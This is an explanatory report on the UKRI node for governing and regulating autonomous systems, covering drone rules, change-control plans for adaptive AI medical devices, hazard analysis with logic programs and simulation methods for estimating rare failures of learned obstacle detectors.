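# The UKRI Governance and Regulation Node and the regulation of autonomous systems that learn

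## What was the node, and what problem did it set out to solve?

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation (the node) was a British research project on how public authorities can approve and oversee autonomous systems. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for it, and Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the University of Edinburgh led it from November 2020 to April 2024. Autonomous systems are systems of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human intervention, such as drones, self-driving cars and surgical robots.

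Existing rules for such systems assume that a person is in charge and can step in, and that a product stays much as it was when an authority approved it. The University of Edinburgh, in *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020), illustrated the difficulty with the aircraft autopilot. An autopilot flies the plane for long stretches, but much of the regulation around it depends on a pilot who anticipates every eventuality and can take control at any moment. The university argued that as machines take over more of the decisions, the existing ways of approving them work less well and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result.

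### Regulation, certification, assurance and liability

A company might want to deliver prescriptions across a town by drone. The drone would fly out of sight of anyone controlling it, and a component trained on camera images would pick a clear place to land. That component makes the drone a learning-enabled system.

Regulation covers the rules the company must follow and the work of the public body that enforces them. In UK aviation, that body is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). UK rules sort drone flights by risk (Law Commission, 2024). A flight beyond the pilot's sight falls outside the lowest-risk category, so the company must send the CAA a risk assessment with measures to reduce each risk, then wait for authorisation.

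Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. In aviation, the authority first certifies a design and then each aircraft that conforms to it. The prescription drone would need certification if it measured three metres or more and flew over crowds, if it carried dangerous goods that put people below at high risk, or if the CAA decided that only certification would control the danger. In practice, the company could not have obtained certification. The Law Commission reported in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) that the UK still had no technical specifications for certifying an uncrewed aircraft. International standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026.

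Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe or otherwise fit for its use. For the drone, it might include test flights, simulations, an analysis of what could go wrong, and a description of the images used to train the landing component. The company produces the assurance, and the CAA judges whether it is good enough.

Liability law determines who pays when something goes wrong. If the drone falls through a greenhouse roof, UK law makes the drone's owner, or a company leasing it long term, pay for the damage without proof of fault. A claim against the manufacturer would instead have to rely on the general law of negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the Law Commission concluded that both need review in light of AI.

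### Taking away the pilot

Under the international rules of the air, the pilot-in-command is responsible for the flight whether or not that person is touching the controls. The pilot may break the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary, and in an emergency might ignore a limit on speed or cruising height. To give a drone the same discretion, programmers would have to foresee the situations it could meet and decide in advance which rules it could break in each. The Law Commission noted that some people regard a complete rulebook of this kind as extraordinarily difficult to write. Other rules don't suit drones because they require the pilot to look out of the aircraft, talk to air traffic control and exchange hand signals with people on the ground.

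Under UK law, a drone flight is autonomous only when no remote pilot is able to intervene. An employee who monitors ten self-flying drones delivering prescriptions, and who could override any of them, would therefore count as a remote pilot. The Law Commission recommended keeping this definition because it makes clear who is responsible. It also thought that flying several aircraft at once would need extra safeguards. One person might miss an emergency on one drone if another had an emergency at the same time.

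When nobody can intervene in a drone's flight, current rules require the operator to allocate the duties a pilot would have had, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission doubted that an operator could sensibly assign those duties to any particular person, and proposed requiring the operator to use a drone capable of meeting them. The rules would then govern the machine's capabilities instead of a person's conduct, and somebody would have to produce convincing evidence of those capabilities.

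### Changing the product after approval

Under the international definition, an aircraft is airworthy if it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A drone whose software has altered itself since approval may not meet that definition, even if it now flies better than before. Aviation authorities let a company update a database without repeating certification, but they require new testing and approval for a change to an operating system. The Law Commission pointed out that in both cases a human designs the change and puts it in place.

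How much machine learning disrupts this arrangement depends on when the learning happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, also discusses a third case, fixed models that developers update often.

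With a frozen model, engineers train the drone's landing component once, test it and fix it before release. Every drone in the fleet carries the same version, and a winter of flying over snow-covered gardens does not change it. The authority can therefore examine a model that will stay the same. But freezing a model does not make it easy to understand. Aviation engineers normally derive each detailed requirement from a broader one and show how the two connect. In a neural network, the detail is thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can trace a single weight back to a requirement such as "avoid people". A frozen model can also become unsuitable when its surroundings change, as when the company starts flying in a region unlike any in the training images.

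If the model is retrained and reissued, the company collects footage from its flights, trains a new version every month or so, and sends it to the fleet. The model does not change between releases. The FAA would put each new version through safety assurance before use, which limits how often the company can update. The company may find a fault quickly in footage from real flights, but assembling the evidence needed to approve the repair takes longer.

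With a continuously learning model, each drone adjusts its own landing component as it flies. Two drones that were identical in the morning may differ by evening, so an authority has no single version to test. A drone might also learn something false, such as that a particular shade of tarmac is always safe. The FAA thinks assurance for these systems has to cover the learning process itself or operate alongside the system while it is in use. It suggested that new regulations might be necessary, with active monitoring or repeated certification, and treated the matter as a subject for research. At the time of the Law Commission's consultation, European guidance applied only to frozen models. The Commission thought it unclear whether adaptive systems would ever be feasible in safety-critical aviation.

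Adaptivity is a system's capacity to change its behaviour after deployment as it meets new data, and it is separate from autonomy. A drone with a frozen model and no remote pilot is autonomous without being adaptive. A diagnostic program that learns from every patient is adaptive, but it has very little autonomy if a doctor checks each result. UKRI combined the two properties when it launched its research programme, describing autonomous systems as technologies that make independent decisions and also learn and change their behaviour. The distinction matters for judging the node's work because a tool that addresses the lack of a pilot may not help with a product that changes. Medical devices raise the problem of changing products most directly, and their regulators have gone furthest in writing rules for it.

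### The node's place in a national programme

The node was part of UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council ran the £33 million programme, and a hub at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London coordinated its work. UKRI funded six nodes, each with its own theme: functionality at Bristol, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester, security at Lancaster, and governance and regulation at Edinburgh. Edinburgh's launch announcement listed a seventh strand, responsibility. The mismatch is probably because UKRI (2021) funded that subject separately, through a £3 million competition for several smaller grants that opened the following February.

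Edinburgh's node received £3.2 million and brought together researchers from Edinburgh, King's College London, Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow and Sussex. The University of Edinburgh's research portal dates the project from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024, which matches the 42 months planned for its two phases. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* instead gives April 2023 as the end date, and the University of Edinburgh's *Research projects within AIAI* (2024) gives October 2024.

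The launch announcement named twenty outside partners. They included a regulator, the CAA, through its Innovation Hub, and NASA's Ames Research Center, which has long experience of aeronautics. Others were large manufacturers, such as BAE Systems and Thales, and smaller firms that specialise in showing that software is safe, such as Adelard and D-RisQ. On the University of Edinburgh's *Partners* page, Optos, which makes eye-imaging equipment, said it was interested in how trust forms among patients, several kinds of practitioner and many regulatory bodies. Ethical Intelligence, an ethics consultancy, wanted to help define the case studies and give researchers access to data.

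### What the team planned

The node's plan contained only aims. The University of Edinburgh's *Research* page for the node describes two main ideas, both relevant to the assumptions above.

The first idea was to study governance throughout design and deployment. Usually, a company finishes a product and then submits it for approval. This works fairly poorly when several organisations build a product through rapid revisions, because the important choices may be made before the regulator is involved or after its involvement ends. The node wanted regulation and development to proceed together. Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems* page describes "co-evolving regulation" with the development of autonomous systems as central to the project.

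The other idea was to study how and why systems fail, and to build tools that gather evidence of failure for developers and regulators. The team took a broad view of failure, which would include a diagnostic system that works worse for one group of patients than another as well as a drone that hits a wall. The launch announcement included the question of whether automated decisions in healthcare would embody fairness, lack of bias and justice. A test for justice is harder to specify than a test for collisions, because someone must first decide what would count as passing.

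That breadth explains the mix of disciplines. The plan divided the work into four "pillars": legal and social studies; the study of responsibility, including models of cause and effect; computational tools; and design ethnography, which was to be part of the other three.

Computer scientists were to build the tools, using formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking a design against a precise specification) and software that processes human language. For the prescription drone, a tool might search for combinations of glare, wind and obstacles that lead to a bad landing. Andrew Ireland's group at Heriot-Watt aimed to anticipate accidents by combining formal models with simulation and less formal kinds of analysis.

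According to Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation*, the lawyer Burkhard Schafer was to explore how a system could embody legal norms and human values. He was also to map the existing ways of governing such systems in order to anticipate new harms. Lachlan Urquhart, also a lawyer, was to work out what trustworthiness means in these systems and turn the answer into a toolkit for developers. Ethicists were to help connect principles such as privacy, fairness and transparency with engineers' fast work cycles.

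Researchers in the social studies of technology, who examine how people and organisations shape a technology while building and using it, were to help the team understand a design process involving many people. The involvement of so many people also bears on who should answer for a harm. Design ethnographers watch and interview people at work to learn what they actually do. The *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page of Horizon, a partner institute at Nottingham, lists improving public understanding of autonomous systems as a further purpose of their analysis.

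The team chose three areas in which to try its methods: mobility, with drones flying beyond the pilot's line of sight as the example; medical AI for screening and diagnosis; and automation in social care. The researchers planned to spend the first 24 months developing a framework and tools on their own test systems. In the remaining 18, they would work with outside partners and regulators to take complete cases through deployment or certification. They hoped the record of those cases would inform what the University of Edinburgh's *TAS Governance Node* page calls "reflexive regulation", in which regulators revise their methods as they gain experience. Horizon also listed a more commercial hope, a shorter certification process for developers.

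The second phase depended on a regulatory process that only partly existed for drones. A partner could apply to the CAA for permission to run a particular operation, but in February 2024, two months before the project ended, the Law Commission found no specifications for certifying the drone itself.

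## How can a regulator approve a medical device that keeps changing?

A company that wants to sell software for reading medical scans has to produce evidence that it works, and that evidence describes one version of the software. If the company later retrains the model on data from new patients, the evidence no longer describes the product in use. If it doesn't retrain the model, it gives up the improvements that new data could bring.

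*Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023) is the node's most direct treatment of this dilemma. It covers devices whose function depends at least partly on AI. Li, Williams and colleagues thought existing demands for evidence helped to explain why diagnostic AI did not yet learn in real time. Companies trained their models and then sold them in a fixed form that no longer learned.

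A frozen model can still fail some patients. Li and colleagues cite a tool for detecting melanoma that did not work on black skin because its developers had trained it on white patients. Retraining on a wider range of patients might fix this. But learning from live data is also risky, because the data may shift. Models of COVID-19 transmission performed poorly as new variants emerged and people changed their behaviour.

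### Two workshops in 2022

The node organised two online workshops on these problems, one on 25 January 2022 about regulating AI software as a medical device and one on 27 April about international alignment. Regulators, companies and academics took part. Gilbert and colleagues (2023), who drew on the same workshops in *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, also list health professionals, healthcare providers and consultants among the participants, and say that the workshops considered the viewpoints of patient groups. A conference abstract, *Regulating AI/ML-enabled Medical Devices in the UK* (2023), calls the events "Chatham House workshops", which presumably means that participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

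The organisers asked participants about their experience with American, British and EU regulators, and then how the UK should position itself between the US and EU systems. Most favoured international convergence, since companies often develop these devices for several markets. They found the framework proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pragmatic and clear, and strongly preferred it for approving devices before sale.

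These were opinions, and Li and colleagues give no attendance figures or vote counts. A company that hopes to sell in America has a commercial reason to want British rules that match American ones, whether or not those rules protect patients better. Frustration with the EU system may also have influenced these opinions. Companies in that system depend on notified bodies, which are independent organisations authorised to assess devices, and participants complained that these bodies were short of capacity and communicated poorly.

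### Expected and unexpected changes

Li and colleagues suggested a "safe harbour" within which a company could modify an approved device without repeating the whole approval process. A safety margin would prevent permitted changes from bringing the device's performance close to a dangerous level. Changes the company had anticipated would receive a light check, while unanticipated ones would receive much fuller scrutiny.

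They also proposed dividing the market into sectors with different requirements, based on how fast the data, the technology and medical practice change, and on how severe the consequences of using the AI could be. A tool that finds fractures on X-rays, for example, might need less frequent checks for shifting data than one that predicts the spread of an infection, because bones change less from year to year than viruses do. But a missed neck fracture could paralyse someone, so slow-changing data alone would not justify light requirements.

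Another possible dividing line was explainability, the extent to which people can understand how a model reaches its results. Li and colleagues thought regulators were already more flexible with models that are easier to explain. But they found no clear and objective standard for measuring explainability, which would make this line difficult to draw.

The proposal does not specify how wide a safety margin should be or who would set it. A predetermined change control plan specifies both for a particular device. The company writes the plan and the regulator approves it in advance. The FDA first envisaged a plan with two parts, a list of the changes the company may make and an "algorithm change protocol" for making and testing them.

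### An invented example: screening eyes

Suppose a company sells a model that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In the first part of its change plan, the company states that it may retrain the model on new photographs from the same kinds of camera, for the same patients and the same disease. In the protocol, it promises to release an update only if the evidence shows that the updated model's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, is above 0.87. The company must also show that the update does not send too many healthy people to a specialist, since a model could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone.

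The company retrains the model and tests it on 200 diseased cases. The update detects 180 of them, a sensitivity of 0.90. This is above the limit, but another 200 cases would probably give a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. The update's true sensitivity could therefore be 0.86, which is below the limit, so the company should not release it on this evidence.

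The company then tests the same update on 800 diseased cases, and the device detects 720 of them. The score is again 0.90, but with four times as many cases the interval is half as wide, from about 0.88 to 0.92. The whole interval now lies above 0.87, so the update passes.

Even this larger test might miss a problem in a small group. If only 60 of the 800 cases came from one ethnic group and the model detected 54 of them, the score for that group would also be 0.90, but with an interval from about 0.82 to 0.98. A regulator worried about a failure like the melanoma tool's would want a separate requirement for such groups, and more cases to test it.

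Next, the company wants the model to detect glaucoma as well. This is a new intended purpose, which the plan does not cover. The 800 cases tested only how well the model detects diabetic damage, so the company would have to apply again, with tests on patients who have glaucoma.

It also matters which version each update is compared with. If the plan had no fixed limit and instead allowed each update to lose up to 0.01 of sensitivity compared with the previous version, five updates could take the model from 0.90 to 0.85. It would then miss 15 diseased cases in every 100 instead of 10, although no single update had broken the rule. If the company had to compare every update with the first approved version, a second loss of 0.01 would fail. The company would need far more than 800 cases to measure such small differences reliably.

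### Changes outside the plan

A company can plan only for changes it can foresee. Li and colleagues acknowledged that predicting changes in performance is difficult, because a model's accuracy depends on how well its training data match the place where people use it. If a clinic replaces its cameras, the eye-screening model may start missing disease even though the company has not changed the code, and a plan for updating the model would not catch this.

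The example also assumes that the company finishes an update and then tests it. A model that learned from every patient would change too often for the company to gather 800 diseased cases between updates. Li and colleagues wanted rules that could accommodate real-time learning, and thought regulators would need to monitor performance in real time against limits set in advance. They did not explain how a company could detect a harmful change before it reached patients, so their proposal is much more convincing for periodic updates than for continuous learning.

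Post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence after a product goes on sale, is meant to catch problems the plan doesn't cover. Li and colleagues thought the FDA had given too little guidance on surveillance and on who must report incidents, so they recommended that the UK combine American-style change plans with surveillance modelled on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which gives manufacturers general reporting duties.

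They also had reservations about the EU system. The regulation focuses on physical harm to individuals, but the harm from a biased model may be visible only across a whole population. It was also unclear which technical documents a company needed to demonstrate performance, and the public could not consult the EU's database of devices.

Surveillance is especially hard in screening. If the model wrongly clears a patient, the clinic may not find out for years unless somebody rechecks a sample of cleared patients. Li and colleagues recommended developing technical standards or automated methods for finding missed cases and bias after deployment. They also wanted manufacturers to provide a link for clinicians to report incidents promptly. The UK government had declined to require one, citing technical complexity. Li and colleagues called this a missed opportunity because complicated procedures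 already discouraged reporting.

### Small companies and overstretched regulators

A change plan may spare a company repeated applications, but the company must still pay for the tests. If one screened patient in twenty had diabetic eye damage, the company in the example would need photographs from about 16,000 patients to find 800 with the disease. A large manufacturer might get these photographs from hospitals it already supplies, while a start-up might have to buy them or wait.

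Li and colleagues reported that small companies already struggled with the cost of compliance and often lacked the legal staff to work out what clinical evidence the EU required. Developers without a contract with a notified body could wait a long time for an answer to a question. Li and colleagues wanted small companies to have priority in regulatory sandboxes, temporary schemes in which companies and regulators try out new approaches together. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, announced in 2017, had nine participants, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson. Gilbert and colleagues note that it also included smaller companies and non-profit organisations, but large corporations dominated.

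Regulators also need expertise. For the eye-screening plan, an assessor would have to judge whether 0.87 was a sensible limit, whether the test photographs resembled real patients and whether the protocol would expose a bad update. Much of the work moves to the first approval, where a mistake could affect every later version. Notified bodies found it hard to recruit people who understood machine learning. Li and colleagues described the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as severely under-resourced. They feared that if the agency handed more work to industry because it lacked staff, applying consistent standards and holding anyone accountable would become harder.

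A distinctive British system would also burden companies, which would have to meet UK rules on top of those in their export markets. Foreign developers would probably design for the larger American and EU markets anyway. The UK might end up accepting devices approved elsewhere while its own companies could not use a UK approval to sell abroad. Li and colleagues saw this as a reason for international alignment, even if the UK's own rules were lighter.

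### Regulating the regulator

Gilbert and colleagues argued that governments should examine a regulation much as regulators examine a device. Their main example was the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Scandals over implants had increased pressure for stricter rules, but the EU introduced them before there were enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments or IT systems to support them. Long delays followed. They reported anecdotal evidence that some companies had begun seeking approval in the US first. They worried about a cycle in which harm to patients leads to excessive restrictions, and shortages of useful products then lead to too little oversight.

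They proposed four steps to break the cycle. Legislators would first define what a regulation is for and assess its likely effects. An independent body would then check the regulation against performance requirements. Once it was in force, officials would collect data in near real time on how well it worked. If something went wrong, they would investigate the cause and correct it. For the 2017 regulation, an impact assessment might have revealed the coming shortage of notified bodies, and a phased introduction might have reduced the delays.

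Gilbert and colleagues admitted that the assessment would have been extremely difficult, because nobody knew how many organisations would go through the arduous process of becoming notified bodies. An independent board would add another layer of bureaucracy, and it would be hard to say in advance what counts as good performance for a complex regulation. Gilbert and colleagues, who argue for flexible rules, also have experience of the industry. Gilbert held share options in Ada Health, a digital health company he advised, and had consulted for others.

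The proposal partly shows how the node's aim of "reflexive regulation" could work in practice, although Gilbert and colleagues do not use the phrase. They drew on workshops, earlier research and the EU's difficulties, rather than the complete cases the node had planned to follow. Their evidence therefore supports the need for feedback better than it supports any particular method of providing it.

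### The rules since 2023

In the United States, the FDA finalised its recommendations for change plans in December 2024, largely keeping to its draft of April 2023, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. The FDA recommends that a company describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The impact assessment is an addition to the two-part plan that Gilbert and colleagues described. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, after which the company need not submit a new application for each change in the plan. The guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk,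 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after Li and colleagues had discussed it as a proposal. Under the Act, high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices, need a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the company specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This rule covers continuous learning directly, but the company still has to predict how the system and its performance will change. The Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices do not yet apply. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

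The UK government announced in 2022 that it would introduce change plans, which would be voluntary at first. It intended them for medical software in general as well as for AI, a broad scope that Gilbert and colleagues called "revolutionary". New rules on surveillance came first, taking effect in mid-2025, according to MHRA's *2025 in MedTech* (2025). MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that the UK's main device regulations, which date from 2002, do not yet formally provide for change plans, although the agency supports their use.

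On 8 May 2026 the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations for comment. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *UK medical devices reform* that the draft includes a route for change plans for medical software. If the draft becomes law, the UK will have both a formal system of change plans and newer surveillance rules, the combination Li and colleagues recommended.

The MHRA has also been testing how the two would work together. In the second phase of its AI Airlock sandbox, from April 2025 to March 2026, it worked with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants, according to its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists change plans and surveillance among the challenges that an earlier pilot found "critical and unresolved".

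The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group hosted by the MHRA, discussed the same issue in March 2026. Its members asked what performance data regulators could see through a change plan, and agreed that the MHRA needed to consider how to build surveillance into the plans (*Summary minutes*, 2026).

The Commission published its recommendations that September. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article by the health technology news service HTN, quotes its warning that as devices became more adaptive, identifying and checking changes before sale would become increasingly impractical under the current framework. The Commission wanted the MHRA to provide a clear way to authorise changes in advance. It also proposed staged authorisations for new models, which the UK government's *Independent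 commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

The L-plate idea resembles an "airlock classification rule" that the government put on hold in 2022. That rule would have let a device with unclear risks go on sale under a temporary classification, while the MHRA monitored and restricted it as if it were high-risk. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock at the same time. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), that phase will focus on surveillance and on managing AI-enabled devices safely throughout their lives.

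## How can developers find failures before a system is certified?

A change plan for a medical device relies on scores, such as the share of diseased eyes a model detects. A certifier also needs to know which cases the model misses, and why. Two cars might have obstacle detectors that each find the vehicle ahead in 99% of images. If one detector's misses are scattered, its car brakes a fraction of a second late, but if the other misses vans for as long as they are half hidden behind a bus, its car may hit one.

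A regulator may have no score for the most dangerous failures. The *Regulation* page of the TAS Functionality Node, a sister project at Bristol, compares a robot that stacks boxes with one that assists in surgery. A regulator can assess the first robot's reliability by counting dropped boxes, but cannot ethically assess the second's by counting surgical accidents.

Counting failures also takes too long when they are rare. A drone that crashes on average in 3 of every 1,000 landings still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 landings without a crash. Duchi, Tedrake and colleagues warned in 2018 that confirming claims about self-driving cars' performance would take billions of miles of testing on real roads.

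### Writing down what counts as failure

Before looking for failures, engineers need a specification, a detailed statement of what the system must do. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) explains why specifications are hard to write for autonomous systems. This roadmap came from a September 2021 workshop of the whole TAS programme. Ramamoorthy was one of its 15 authors, so it does not represent the node's own position.

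The UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers pick up what this means from an instructor, but a program needs a more exact rule. The Highway Code also tells drivers not to pull out if doing so would make another driver slow down. To specify this, a programmer has to make an assumption about what the other driver will do. If the assumption is wrong, the car could follow its specification and still cause a crash.

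Some assumptions are so obvious that developers don't think to write them down. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller from this requirement checks the worst case, in which the walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller can satisfy it. An engineer then has to add the assumption that walls stay still. A drone delivering parcels in a city would need far more of these assumptions, including ones about other aircraft and gusts between buildings, and its makers could not be sure they had listed them all.

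In medicine, the requirement may be vague. Radiologists have never fully written down how they read a scan, so developers may require only that a model agree with radiologists. A model can do this by relying on irrelevant features of the images instead of signs of disease, as some systems for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays did.

### A car door that unlocks in a skid

*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023), which the node's grant supported, proposed a way to look for wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings. The method starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that examines how a system's parts control one another as well as how they break. The paper's example was a control unit that locks a car's doors when the car moves and unlocks them when it stops.

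STPA has four steps:

1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Here the loss is death or injury. A passenger might open a door while the car is moving, or be trapped in a stationary car that is on fire. The doors must therefore be locked if the car is moving, and only then.
2. They describe how the system controls itself. Sensors send a pulse when the wheels turn. The unit takes the pulse to mean that the car is moving and sends a signal to lock the doors.
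3. They ask when each control action would be dangerous. The unit might fail to lock the doors, lock them at the wrong time or lock them too late. The engineers then write a rule to prevent this: send the lock signal when there is a wheel pulse, and only then.
4. They look for loss scenarios, sets of causes that could still lead to an accident.

The method offers no automated help with the fourth step, which its originator, Nancy Leveson, called the usual "magic" one. Innes and colleagues wanted to give engineers some help by writing the design as a logic program, a set of facts and rules from which software draws conclusions. The design amounts to a chain in which each statement is true exactly when the next one is:

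car moving ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ wheel pulse ⇔ lock signal ⇔ doors locked

The control unit is responsible only for the link between the pulse and the lock signal. The other three links are assumptions about the road, the sensors and the locks. If they all hold, the program can prove that the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving.

An ordinary logic program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. With no information about the doors, it would conclude that they were unlocked. Innes and colleagues used an extended form that can also require evidence that a statement is false, so the program reports a violation only when it can show that the car is moving and the doors are unlocked, or that the car is stationary and the doors are locked.

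Innes and colleagues then dropped the assumption that a moving car's wheels are always turning, while keeping the rule that turning wheels mean a moving car. They chose this link between the wheels and the car's movement because a failed sensor or lock produces an ordinary component fault. If the car moves while its wheels are still, there is no pulse, so the unit sends no lock signal and the doors unlock at speed, even though every component has worked as designed. They adapted the example from one about aircraft brakes, and they note that it is closely related to an accident involving an Airbus A320 in Warsaw.

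The logic program cannot determine whether a car could move with its wheels still, so the team used CARLA, a driving simulator that models tyres, engines and road surfaces. They considered eight physical factors, including friction, wheel speed and the turning force on the wheels. In their scenario, a moving car skidded when the road's friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. CARLA produced an animation and a log of the measurements for an engineer to review. This tests whether a scenario is physically plausible but doesn't estimate how often it would occur on real roads.

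Innes and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept. They translated the broken assumption into simulator settings by hand, and already knew that a rolling wheel needs friction. The study therefore shows how to connect the two kinds of software, but it gives no evidence that they would find a hazard experienced engineers had overlooked. The logic also left out delays between sensing and acting, even though locking a door too late is one of the hazards. The team wanted to build tools to help with the translation and try more realistic cases. They did not want full automation, because they thought an engineer must judge whether a scenario is feasible.

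The door-lock unit does not learn, and finding a flawed assumption in a system like it does not certify a system that learns. Engineers wrote the unit's only rule and could put it straight into the proof, but a neural network that recognises obstacles contains no comparable rule. If the network also changes in use, a proof about one version may not hold for a later one. The method could still expose bad assumptions in the conventional parts around a network, such as the brakes.

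### Attaching probabilities to rules

In the door-lock program, each link either holds or fails. The programming language ProbLog lets an engineer attach a probability to a rule instead. If a person is thirsty with probability 0.3, and a thirsty person wants a drink with probability 0.9, ProbLog calculates a probability of 0.27 that the person is thirsty and wants a drink.

In *Intention Recognition With ProbLog*, Smith, Belle and Petrick (2022) used ProbLog to infer what an elderly resident of a smart home was trying to do. Belle was a co-investigator on the node. Their program combined the time of day with actions such as fetching a bowl, and chose the most probable of eight intentions. When it had a record of every action, it was right in 75% of cases. The researchers generated these cases with a script, so no real resident took part.

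An engineer can read the program's rules and trace a mistake, such as a reminder to take medicine with dinner when the person is only getting a snack. But someone had to set each probability by hand, and Smith and colleagues thought the program's accuracy was too low for high-risk uses.

### Rare misses by a learned detector

Innes and Ramamoorthy worked on learned perception more directly, in two papers that acknowledge the node's grant. In one, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), they studied a car following 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. The car in front brakes suddenly. The car behind uses a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images, and brakes if the network detects one within ten metres. The researchers counted any measured gap below two metres as a crash.

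Simulated images look too unlike real ones to fairly test a network that detects vehicles. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided simulated images by building a perception error model, which predicts how likely the real detector is to detect a vehicle in a given situation. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real traffic photographs, using each obstacle's type, position, angle and visibility. During a simulation, the error model determines at each moment whether the car detects the vehicle ahead.

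Crashes were still too rare to find by running the simulation repeatedly, so the researchers used importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a crash requires a detector to miss three images in a row, and it misses each with probability 0.01. Crashes then happen once in a million runs. If the tester raises the probability of a miss to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each miss is now 50 times too likely, so the tester counts each crash as 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 of a crash, or 8 millionths. One eighth of 8 millionths is one millionth, which is the true crash rate, and the tester can get close to it with a few hundred runs.

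The correction works badly if the artificial crashes are unlike the ones that would really happen. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a second network to set the probability of a miss according to the distance between the cars. They ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, they adjusted the network to produce more runs like the most dangerous ones, giving more weight to those that were likely in reality. They then used a final 100 simulations to estimate the probability of a crash.

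| Method | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector misses half of all images | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half of all images | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Making the detector miss half of all images caused the most crashes, but the estimate rose about 18,000-fold when the researchers ran more simulations. Most of those crashes involved extremely unlikely strings of misses. The adaptive method left the detector nearly as accurate as usual at safe distances and made it fail only as the cars came close. Developers can learn from this where misses matter most, which a count of crashes would not show.

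The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is much less useful as a measure of safety on the road. Its standard error was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody could run enough plain simulations to check it. It also covers only crashes caused by missed detections in this one scenario. If worn brakes caused a crash once in a million such stops, that risk would be 200 million times larger than the estimate.

The error model was also fairly crude. Given one vehicle the detector had found and one it had missed, the model would rate the found vehicle as easier to detect about 78% of the time. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledged that it left out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. These omissions could make the estimate far too low, because low sun might blind a real camera for several seconds, while the model treated each miss as independent, given the vehicle's details and position.

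Importance sampling can also fail to converge when simulations are long. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tests a different method on a car changing lanes on a highway. The tester runs a batch of simulations, discards the safest and copies the more dangerous ones up to the moment they crossed a danger threshold. The copies then continue with fresh random errors, and the tester repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one run in ten passes at each of four thresholds, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

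This method gave better estimates than plain simulation or importance sampling, with fewer runs. It measures danger by how close a car comes to breaking a traffic rule written in formal logic, so someone must first write precise versions of rules like those in the Highway Code.

The detector in the braking study was a frozen model. If its maker retrained it, the old error model might no longer describe its mistakes, and the maker would have to build a new one and repeat the sampling. A company could do this for each release under a change plan, but not for a detector that changed with every journey.

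### Approving a system whose behaviour changes

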